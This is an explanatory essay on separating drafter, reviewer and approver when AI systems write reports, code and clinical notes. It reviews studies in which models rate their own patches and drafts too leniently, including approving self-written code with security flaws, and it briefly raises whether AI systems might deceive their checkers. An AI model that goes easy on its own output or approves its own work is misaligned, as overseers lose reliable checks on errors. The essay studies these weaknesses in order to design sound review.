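# Separating drafter, reviewer and approver when AI systems produce the work

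## The three roles and the rule that keeps them apart

Separation of duties is the rule that no person or system may carry out every step of a task alone. Accountants, banks and armed forces have long relied on it. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another approves it, or two officers must each turn a key. The rule now also applies to AI systems, which produce finished work that people rely on (work products), such as reports, court filings, clinical notes, operating procedures and computer code. Somebody has to check each work product for errors, and somebody has to decide whether to release it.

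Three roles cover these steps. The drafter produces the content. The reviewer examines the draft for errors and reports them, but cannot release the draft. The approver can release or reject the work, and answers for that decision. AI drafting adds a requester, who instructs the AI system to produce the draft. Before AI drafting, the person who took on a report usually also wrote it, so this role didn't need a separate name.

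### One report through three pairs of hands

Suppose a consulting firm owes a hospital group a report on electricity costs at the group's three sites. An analyst, the requester, uploads a year of meter readings and the supplier's price lists to an AI system and asks for thirty pages. The system, as drafter, returns them within minutes. It works only from the files and instructions, so the draft will lack anything the client told the analyst by phone unless the analyst typed it in. The system is not accountable for its work, since the firm cannot discipline it and the client cannot sue it. The analyst is accountable for the instructions and the choice of files.

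One of those files was last year's price list. The draft therefore prices the largest site's two million kilowatt-hours a year at 18 pence each instead of the current 22, which understates its annual bill by £80,000. The text around the figure reads well, and the columns add up.

The reviewer is a colleague who had no part in the request. She compares the draft with the source files and the client's original brief. She finds the old price, notes it with the page number, and adds two smaller points. She is responsible for checking carefully and reporting everything she finds. She does not rewrite the page, because she would then become one of its drafters and someone else would have to check her correction.

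The approver is a partner in the firm. He sees the corrected draft, the reviewer's list, and what the analyst did about each item. He has to judge whether the client can safely act on the report, and he is the one the client will call if it turns out to be wrong. His recorded sign-off releases one specific version. If the analyst later asks the system to shorten the summary, the system may also change a figure, and the partner has not signed that new text.

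Organisations draw the line between reviewer and approver in different places. Guidance for medical device makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1997) described some companies where reviewers only advise a manager, who decides what to do, and others where reviewers can commit money to a fix themselves. FDA accepted either arrangement if the company documented which one it used. But it required a design to be reviewed and approved before release, with a date and signature on record. The section "Sign-off in drug manufacturing, law and audit" covers drug regulators' own sign-off rules.

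### Where the rule comes from

The rule is plainest in accounting. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets the control standards for federal agencies. Under its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, managers assign different people to authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods. A cashier who steals from the till then has to hide the theft from the bookkeeper, who could falsify an entry but has no access to the till.

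GAO concedes that two employees can defeat the arrangement by colluding. If a small office has too few people to split the work, managers must design another control to cover the risk. GAO also prefers controls that prevent a bad event to those that detect it afterwards, because prevention is generally more cost-effective. Sign-off before release is a preventive control, and it can catch a wrong figure before the hospital group sets its budget, when a correction is much more useful.

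Banks call their version maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and another, the checker, confirms it before it takes effect. Supervisors insisted on such splits because of experience. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reported in an early version of the Basel Committee's framework for internal control in banks that supervisors who study major losses from poor controls typically find a lack of segregation among the main causes. Its example is a person who runs both the front office of a trading business, which makes the trades, and the back office, which records and settles them. That person can lose money and then hide the loss in the records.

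BIS also warned against letting one person assess a borrower's loan documents and then monitor the same borrower after the bank has paid out, even though that person handles no cash. Presumably, someone who has judged a loan file sound has a reason not to notice later that it was bad. Anyone who reviews a document they helped to make is in a similar position. National regulators have since written the principle into their own rules. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2018), for example, requires banks to have both segregation of duties and dual control, and to put possible conflicts of interest under independent monitoring.

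The equivalent for nuclear weapons is the two-person rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task at hand and know the applicable safety and security requirements, so a guard who could not tell a right step from a wrong one would not count as the second person. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) similarly pairs an "incorrect act" with an "unauthorized procedure".

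The two people on a weapon watch each other work, whereas a document reviewer usually comes in afterwards and can see what the drafter produced but not how. The closest precedent for this kind of review is the independent reviewer in medical device design. A regulation that FDA explained in 1997 required every formal design review to include at least one person without direct responsibility for the design stage under review. FDA's reason was that people who are too close to a design may overlook its errors. Reviewers could come from the same company, and FDA admitted that a small company would struggle to find anyone completely independent. But reviewers should not have taken a significant part in the work they were reviewing, and they needed technical competence at least comparable to the developers'.

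The guidance describes a small manufacturer that showed a new device to several surgeons on its advisory board, who all thought it was terrific. For the final design review, the company invited two experienced operating-room nurses. Nurses turned out to be the device's main users, and no one had asked any of them before. The two nurses disliked some of its features, and after further market research the company changed the design. The developers had asked the wrong people, and more checking by the same group would probably not have revealed this.

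FDA has since dropped its explicit requirement for an independent reviewer. *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) acknowledges that the new device regulation omits the old wording, as several commenters had pointed out. The new regulation, in effect since 2 February 2026 according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide, is based on an international standard, ISO 13485. That standard calls for representatives of the functions concerned with the stage under review, plus other specialists, and manufacturers may choose which individuals to send. A review in which everyone present had worked on the stage no longer breaks an express rule. FDA wanted companies to have the flexibility to balance their staffing against independent review, whose contribution it still called important. It did not dispute its older point about people who are too close to the work, and lawyers writing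 in the National Law Review think independent reviewers are still strongly encouraged. The change suggests that independent review can be hard to staff, but it isn't evidence that insiders catch as many errors as independent reviewers do.

### Stopping fraud and catching mistakes

A second person can stop fraud or catch an honest mistake, and writers on internal control often don't distinguish between the two purposes. GAO's definition of segregation of duties mentions error alongside misuse and fraud, but its longer explanation covers only fraud, waste and abuse. BIS also worries about people who manipulate data or take assets. FDA's 1997 guidance instead describes a conscientious designer who is too familiar with the work.

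What the second person needs depends on whether the purpose is to prevent fraud or to catch mistakes. To prevent fraud, she has to control a step that the fraudster needs and have no share in the gain, but she need not be especially good at the work. The prospect of her checking helps by itself since, as GAO notes, a higher chance of detection and prosecution deters people. It can't deter honest mistakes, because the people who make them don't know they are doing so. To catch a mistake, the second person has to read the draft, know the subject well enough to see what is wrong, and have the source material to hand. A colleague who countersigns without reading still makes fraud slightly harder, but she won't catch the wrong electricity price.

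Fraud controls fail when people conspire, but error controls can fail even when everyone is honest and careful. Two careful colleagues who rely on the same outdated price list will approve the same wrong figure, and their signatures will look like two separate checks.

AI drafting mostly raises the problem of mistakes rather than fraud. Nobody stood to gain from the old price in the hospital report, and the analyst wanted the right answer. But a requester can deliberately order a misleading draft, and whether an AI system might deceive the people who check it is a serious question for the companies that build the most capable systems. A firm that pays invoices based on AI-written summaries needs its fraud controls as much as ever. In an ordinary report or clinical note, however, the reviewer is looking for unintended errors, so the old device rule, which calls for a competent reviewer from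 outside the work, is a better model than the bank's second signature.

### What AI drafting unsettles

All these versions of the rule assume that we can tell who did the work. This is less clear with an AI draft, because no person wrote it. The analyst who typed the request could be considered the drafter of the report or its first reviewer.

There is a case for calling the analyst a reviewer. She wrote none of the sentences and, like any reviewer, reads them for the first time when they appear on her screen. If she counts as a reviewer, the firm can say that the machine drafted, the analyst reviewed and the partner approved, and it has kept three roles separate with two people.

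The analyst's reading of the draft does not replace an outside review, even though she comes fresh to the sentences. She framed the task and picked the files, one of which was out of date, and she is badly placed to notice a fault that began with her own choice. She also wants the job finished. FDA's 1997 test is whether a person took a significant part in the activity under review, and by that test the requester belongs on the drafter's side. She should certainly read the draft and correct what she can, but this is self-review, which means checking by the same model or person that produced or requested the draft. An analyst who rewrites half the pages is also reviewing her own work, because she and the system are then joint drafters.

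When an AI system replaces the human author, the reviewer also loses the author's knowledge of where the work is weak. FDA observed that designers are best able to explain a design's good features and most likely to know its weak points, and it urged reviewers to work with them. An analyst who had built the cost table by hand could tell her reviewer which figures she was unsure of. If the system built it, she may not know which figures are doubtful.

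Accounts also make the roles harder to tell apart. Organisations usually enforce separation through logins. GAO gives the example of managers who tie the power to authorise transactions to a person's system credentials. An AI system that works inside the analyst's account can do whatever her account can do. It may draft the report, enter a comment that the figures are correct and, if the settings allow, mark the report as approved, all under her name. Programmers face the same problem with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for review and approval before they are merged into the main code. The section "Who may approve AI-written code" covers the rule on requesters at GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code. Separate accounts do not guarantee separate people either, since one person can direct two AI systems under two logins. The log will then show a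 drafter and a reviewer, although only one person was involved.

Faster drafting also creates more checking. If an analyst needs eight working days to write a thirty-page report and a reviewer needs half a day to check it against its sources, one reviewer can keep up with sixteen analysts. If each analyst instead produces two such drafts a day with an AI system, checking them takes a full day, so each analyst needs her own reviewer. The figures are invented, and a real firm would not have clients for all those reports, but some increase in checking is hard to avoid. Slow writing used to limit the reviewer's workload without anyone planning it. When drafts take very little time to produce, a firm has to limit their number, pay for more checking, or accept less thorough checks. Checks can become less thorough without anyone deciding that they should, even while every report is still signed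 off.

This leaves three questions. Why does self-review fail, for the model that wrote the draft and for the person who asked for it? What does independence add when the second reviewer may be another AI system or a tired colleague? And how can an organisation arrange sign-off so that the approver's name means that somebody actually made a decision?

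## Why an AI system misjudges its own output

When an analyst asks an AI system to check a report it has just written, the check can fail for three reasons. The system may rate the draft too highly because the conversation presents it as the system's own work. It may favour text that resembles its own, even when nobody says who wrote it. Or it may lack the fact that would expose a mistake. These causes need different remedies. A fresh session, in which the model sees the draft but not the conversation that produced it, can reduce the model's leniency towards its own work but can't supply a missing fact.

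### Self-attribution bias

If the system drafts a report and the analyst then types "check this for mistakes", the draft appears in the conversation as the model's own message. If she pastes the same draft into a new conversation, it appears in her message instead. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rate an output more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own, a tendency they call self-attribution bias.

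Their clearest test used computer code. They took problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and kept those that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong repairs would be common. Each model wrote one repair, or patch, for each problem, then rated its correctness on a ten-point scale in three formats. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, with no author named. In the same-turn format, the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the model wrote the patch in an earlier reply, and the user then asked it for a rating. The researchers separately ran each problem's official tests to learn which patches were right.

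AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the ratings separated right from wrong patches. It is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests higher than a randomly chosen one that failed, counting a tie as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, rated its own patches at baseline, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. So GPT-5 rated the failing patch higher in about 1% of pairs at baseline, and in about 8% to 11% when it rated the patches as its own.

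These three figures are for GPT-5's code and are not an average. The study covered ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all showed the bias in at least some tasks.

The ratings did not rise evenly. Wrong patches gained the most, while correct ones moved less, and this is the worst pattern for anyone who relies on a cut-off. Suppose a firm accepts every patch that the model rates at 7 or more. A wrong patch that would get a 5 in a new conversation might get a 7 in the old one and go through, while the correct patches were going through anyway. (The numbers are invented.)

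Khullar and colleagues also asked models whether to approve, block or escalate pull requests that contained a security flaw. The researchers had induced the models to write the flawed code by planting misleading comments in the software. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. An organisation that lets a coding system approve its own pull requests relies on this kind of judgement.

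Simply telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. The researchers kept the patch in the user's message and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. For a given model, the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other. The large shifts came when the patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model really had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rated patches that GPT-5 had written, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributing formats.

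This makes the bias easy to miss. A developer who wants to know whether a model can check its own code will probably test how it rates a fixed set of sample patches written by others. The developer might measure 0.99 on that set and expect the same in daily use, where the model rates patches it has just written. Khullar and colleagues compare the pattern to people's commitment to their own past choices, which the next section discusses.

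More reasoning did not reliably help. Many recent models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and developers can set how much of this text a model may produce. When the researchers varied the allowance for Claude Sonnet 4, its bias in rating risky code did not fall consistently. In some cases longer reasoning did weaken the bias, perhaps because it put more distance between the patch and the rating. Moving the work to a new conversation is the simpler fix, and the researchers themselves call the failure relatively easy to avoid in this way. (The section "What a second AI reviewer adds" covers experiments with such fresh sessions.)

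The size of the effect is uncertain. The prompts were short and simple, whereas a real coding session may run to hundreds of turns. Results were mixed for essays by other writers, with average shifts ranging from 0.74 points towards leniency for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points towards severity for Google's Gemma 3 27B. One reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, doubted that the correctness ratings carried much information, because nearly all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The reader added that this would not make the bias less interesting, which seems right, since the bias is a change in the rating of the same patch.

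OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the models in this study. The closest work on newer models varies the authorship label and does not repeat the code experiment. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of story elements labelled as either the model's own selection or another language model's. All ten gave higher marks to sets labelled as their own, and it made no difference who had actually chosen them. The gap was about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

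This result is close in size to the label effect in the code study, since 0.4 points on that scale is about 7% of the range and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the label effect weak because the position of the text in the conversation moved ratings much further.

*Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models an argument against an answer. When the prompt added that the model had produced the argument itself in an earlier session, all seven changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. On moral dilemmas, models committed to a judgement far more often when the prompt called it their own past judgement, but the effect was much smaller in the five newer models. Such labels may therefore be becoming less influential. It is still unclear whether the stronger effect of text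 in a model's own turn has also weakened.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by others. Studies of it usually hide the author and ask the model to choose between different texts. Khullar and colleagues tested for a different bias by keeping the text the same and changing the conversation around it. A model can have one bias without the other. In the LessWrong discussion, they explained that models in their code experiment were, at baseline, hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches.

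Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave an early explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Models rated their own texts above others that human readers thought equally good. All three models in the study could also distinguish their own text from text by people or other models more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this recognition, self-preference rose or fell in proportion.

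*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that a model may favour its own output simply because the text is familiar. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its own text has low perplexity for it. The models in the study gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whether or not the model had written it. On this account, a model can favour its own drafts without recognising them as its own.

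Both results leave open whether a model prefers its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding tasks, where the right answer is known. Each of 11 models compared its own answers with those of seven others, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. On the mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts in its own favour were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On the knowledge questions, it did so 73% of the time.

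The two results are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right in 190 of 200 comparisons and wrong in 10. If it picks its own answer in all 190 cases and in 9 of the other 10, about 95% of its verdicts in its own favor are correct, but it has missed nine of its ten errors. That may be good enough for a developer who ranks models by their answers, but a reviewer's job is to catch those ten errors.

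However, the nine misses may be due to the difficulty of the problems rather than favouritism. A model that got a problem wrong probably finds it hard, and may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For each question that a model had answered badly, they found an equally bad answer by a different model and asked the first model to judge it against the better answer. If the first model chose the other model's bad answer as often as its own, it was not favouring itself. When they repeated four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured.

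The remainder varied by model. On one set of everyday requests, the smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, but no surplus was left after the correction. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did so only 22.3% of the time, but 11.9 points remained after the correction. This suggests that real favouritism makes up more of the problem in more capable models. The two studies disagree about reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that models that reasoned at length before the verdict defended their wrong answers less often, while Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of this after correcting for uncertainty. Both studies tested models that are now old, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

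A wrong answer passes whether the model is biased or merely unsure, so the difference may not matter to somebody who needs the error found. It does affect the choice of remedy, because hiding the author's name won't help a model that can't tell good work from bad.

Newer models still favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing better answers does not make a model look biased. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other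 models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller.

Doctors did not mark these answers, so the experiment does not show which ranking was right. A model might rank its own answer first because it used the same criteria to write the answer and to judge it. This is a lesser fault than favoring the answer because it is its own, but it is no better for review. If a model treats a drug interaction as too minor to mention, it will leave the interaction out of its draft and then rate the draft as complete.

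*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human judgement as an additional standard and found that most of the models it tested were more favourable to related models than human raters and unrelated models were. For Claude Sonnet 4 judging the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the excess was 7.6 percentage points. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found a modest leniency of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They were less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, even after correcting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. As Ansari and colleagues report, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even when models use a checklist of yes-or-no questions about objective criteria.

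The main evidence against all this comes from Chae and colleagues, who had ten models rate sets of story elements blind before adding labels. The models had built each set by picking 20 elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no set contained any model's own prose. Seven of the ten rated their own sets higher, but the average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two models that gave almost everything the same mark. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple program to name the right model half the time, against one time in ten by chance. The familiarity explanation fits this result well, since the bias disappeared along with the model's own wording. The task was a matter of taste, though, so the result may not carry over to medical answers or code.

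### Missing knowledge

The hospital report in the previous section priced electricity at 18 pence because the analyst had uploaded last year's price list. Even an unbiased model would pass that figure if it had only that list, because it would lack the current price when checking the report, just as it did when drafting it.

Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying to do so could make their answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes this work and a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found no study showing successful self-correction with feedback from a prompted model alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Some models also changed right answers to wrong ones. A request to look for mistakes implies that there are some, so a model that cannot tell where they are may change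 something that was correct.

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in two places. Tsui put it either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently had the knowledge.

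Tsui tested 14 openly available models that do not reason before they answer. On school mathematics problems, they reached the right answer in 88% of cases when the error was the user's and in 18% when it was their own. Tsui calls this relative drop the self-correction blind spot. It was about 80% on these problems (1 − 0.18/0.88) and averaged 64.5% across models and three sets of problems. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%.

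This blind spot is closer to self-attribution bias than to ignorance. Tsui reduced it by 89.3% just by adding the word "Wait" after the error. Models that reason before they answer had little or no blind spot, probably because their training data contained many examples of reconsidering an answer. The 64.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to current reasoning models. These results are compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that reasoning does not fix leniency, because they asked models to judge finished work. A model may correct errors as it works and still judge the finished result too leniently.

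Tsui had planted those errors, and the results were different for errors that models had made themselves. When three small models were shown their own uncorrected errors as if someone else had made them, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui points out that this is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, because a model may have missed the rest for lack of knowledge or for some other reason. Still, for these models, hiding the authorship would have fixed only about one in ten of these errors.

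That share must vary widely between models and tasks. GPT-5 at baseline ranked its own failed patches below its successful ones almost perfectly, so its ratings evidently reflected some signs of error in code it had got wrong itself. A low rating doesn't correct a patch, but it's enough to send it back. When a model has never had the relevant facts, its ratings can't reflect such signs, and a better model makes little difference. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) repeated an earlier project in which a 2025 model had written diary-like entries about a real person's life. Two runs with 2026 models, including GPT-5.4, used the same inputs. Raters compared the entries with the documented record of that life, and both runs failed on every one of the 60 sampled days. The experiment covered one life and tested drafting rather than checking, but a model that invents a scene because it lacks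 information also has nothing to check the scene against.

### When outside evidence helps

A self-check can work if it brings in information the model lacked when it wrote the draft. Suppose the system that wrote the hospital report looks up the supplier's current prices before checking the cost table, and finds 22 pence where the draft has 18. The two numbers differ, so the system's opinion of its own draft matters much less. Software tests help in the same way, because a test can fail however highly the model rates the patch.

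The studies described here support using outside evidence in a self-check mainly by showing what happens without it. Huang and colleagues' negative result concerned correction without external feedback. Khullar and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, scored the models' opinions against test results. A coding system that had run those tests would have had results showing which of its patches failed, and would not have needed to rate them. None of these experiments measured how many errors a self-check with tests or retrieved sources finds in ordinary work, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, though there is strong reason to expect one.

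The evidence used to check a draft has to be independent of it. If the system checks its table against the uploaded price list, every figure will match, and the analyst will have no reason to question its confident report. Tests that a model writes for its own code have the same weakness. A model that misreads "round each bill up to the next pound" as "round to the nearest pound" will make the same mistake in both the code and the test, so the test will pass.

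Somebody must also decide what to look up. Without instructions on what to check, a model will tend to verify the claims it identifies as doubtful, and these may not include a claim that rests on a gap in its information. A firm can address this with a fixed rule, such as requiring the system to trace every price to a dated source and show the date. That rule would have put last year's date next to the 18 pence, and the analyst would have had a fair chance of noticing it if she read that far.

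## Why people miss errors in drafts they asked for

The analyst may miss errors in the hospital report, even though she seems better placed to check it than the system that wrote it, since she can ring the supplier and has no attachment to the system's sentences. She may read what she expects to read, trust the draft because a machine produced it, overlook what it leaves out, or spend the time it saved her on other work. Researchers have good evidence that people misplace trust in machines, but much less on how requesting a draft affects the way people check it.

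### Reading what one expects to read

A person who requests a draft already has an idea of what the answer should look like. If the analyst asks for the annual cost at each of three sites, she will look for three costs and a total, and she will find them. She is unlikely to wonder which year's prices the system used, because she believes she settled that when she uploaded the price list.

The closest experiments tested people proofreading their own writing. In the early 1990s, psychologists gave students half an hour to write an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, the students looked for errors such as "student like" in place of "student life". They caught fewer in their own essays than in essays they had never seen. But students caught more errors in somebody else's essay when they had first read a correct version of it than when it was unfamiliar, so knowing what a text should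 say can also help. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, the psychologists concluded that people probably miss errors in their own text because they know it extremely well, rather than because they wrote it.

Even this effect may be fragile. Later researchers tracked people's eyes as they proofread, and in their first experiment they found no disadvantage in proofreading one's own text. In the second, people studied their texts beforehand to become over-familiar with them, but the disadvantage was still weak enough to be chance.

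A requester doesn't know the draft by heart, because she didn't write it. She is more like the student who has previewed someone else's essay, and her knowledge should help her wherever it is right. But the students had studied a correct version. The analyst doesn't know that her price list is out of date, so she expects to see a price of 18 pence.

The eye-tracking experiments also showed that readers catch misspellings more often than correctly spelled words that are wrong in context. AI systems rarely misspell words. Their mistakes tend to be real words and plausible numbers, so their drafts contain few of the errors that proofreaders spot most easily.

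The analyst has also already made a decision, and people tend to stand by their decisions. If she found the old price, she would have to redo the work. It is hard to say how much this matters with AI drafts, because participants in the main experiments on checking machine output had no part in requesting the material they checked.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later among doctors using software that advises them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans, and showed them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from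 a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly with right suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones. Part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping, since the comparison is not with unaided reading. Still, the inexperienced radiologists were mostly following the suggestions, given how much less accurate they were when the suggestions were wrong.

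Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound recommendations, so the drop was probably larger in the three with errors.

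Both groups had the model's advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that does include this comparison. Participants were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, so it is reasonable to trust a system that is usually right. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and a thirty-page report with cost tables takes much longer to verify than a single rating.

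Asking the system for its reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors gave one diagnosis on their own, a second after seeing a model's answer, and a third after seeing the model's reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first and sometimes worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The doctors tended to rate the biased answers lower, so they were not simply fooled. The estimates are very imprecise, and an unchanged diagnosis may only mean that the model was not useful.

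Fluent prose ought to make automation bias worse. Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but AI drafts are rarely clumsy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The radiologists saw a rating without persuasive prose, so automation bias can evidently occur without fluent text.

All these people had a problem to solve as well as a machine's answer, but someone who receives a finished draft may never form their own view to compare with it.

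### Omissions and the patient-message simulation

The analyst might notice a wrong price because it is on the page. If the draft omits the standing charge, she sees a table that looks complete, and she will notice the gap only if she already has a list of what the table should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, gives this as the reason omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

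Medicine has the most direct evidence on both kinds of error, because many doctors now receive AI drafts of documents that they would otherwise write and must still sign. For example, when a patient sends a question, the software puts a draft reply under it, and the doctor can send the draft, edit it or start again.

Biro and colleagues simulated this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typing error in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood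 clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Only one of the 20 doctors caught and corrected all four errors, and at least 13 missed any given error. The average miss rate (the share of real errors that a reader fails to report) was about two-thirds. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unedited.

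The ketoacidosis draft shows how a reader can miss an omission. Its general advice about stomach viruses may well have seemed a sensible reply to a parent. It left out the emergency, and only five doctors flagged this. But doctors also missed the misspelt medicine, which was visible in the text, so the simulation is better evidence that people miss errors in general than that omissions are especially hard to notice.

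Nineteen of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant, and that overworked doctors welcome anything that promises relief. If they are right, doctors could miss a larger share of a better drafting system's errors because they would be less watchful, though the miss rate could matter less because errors would be rarer.

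Twenty doctors are a small sample, and the patients were fictitious. A doctor who had treated that child might have remembered something that made the stomach bug implausible. The doctors may also have read less carefully than they do at work, because no one would have been harmed in the exercise.

### Where the saved time goes

AI drafting saves time, but people don't necessarily spend that time on checking. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) timed six emergency doctors in Seoul as they wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, the doctors went through the same cases in a different order, this time editing AI drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0, including reading, checking and editing the draft.

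The edited notes also stayed close to the drafts. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.83 against the AI draft and 0.69 against the same doctor's own handwritten version. Song and colleagues concluded that most of the doctors refined the draft instead of producing new text. However, one of the six doctors produced edited notes that were about as close to his or her own version as to the AI's.

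An audit of the 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a much better result than in the patient-message simulation, but it rests on a single error. The error was also easy to spot for anyone who compared the note with the record, because the procedure appeared only in the note.

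The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues looked up the notes that the doctors had written by hand for those cases, and in 21 of 36 the doctor had left out the same item. They reasonably take this as a sign that the missing items were minor. It may also explain why reviewers miss omissions, since a doctor who wouldn't think to include something is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. The audit did not test whether the doctors restored the missing items when they edited the drafts.

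The shorter time did not produce worse notes. Three other emergency doctors, who did not know which version they were reading, rated the edited notes 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and the handwritten ones 4.20. They rated the unedited drafts 4.45. Editing made the notes more concise but slightly lowered their scores for completeness and correctness. This drop disappeared in a smaller analysis that kept the raters from seeing the same draft repeatedly. So a quick look was probably enough for most of these drafts. The doctors who did the editing had also seen every case an hour before, which may have made them faster.

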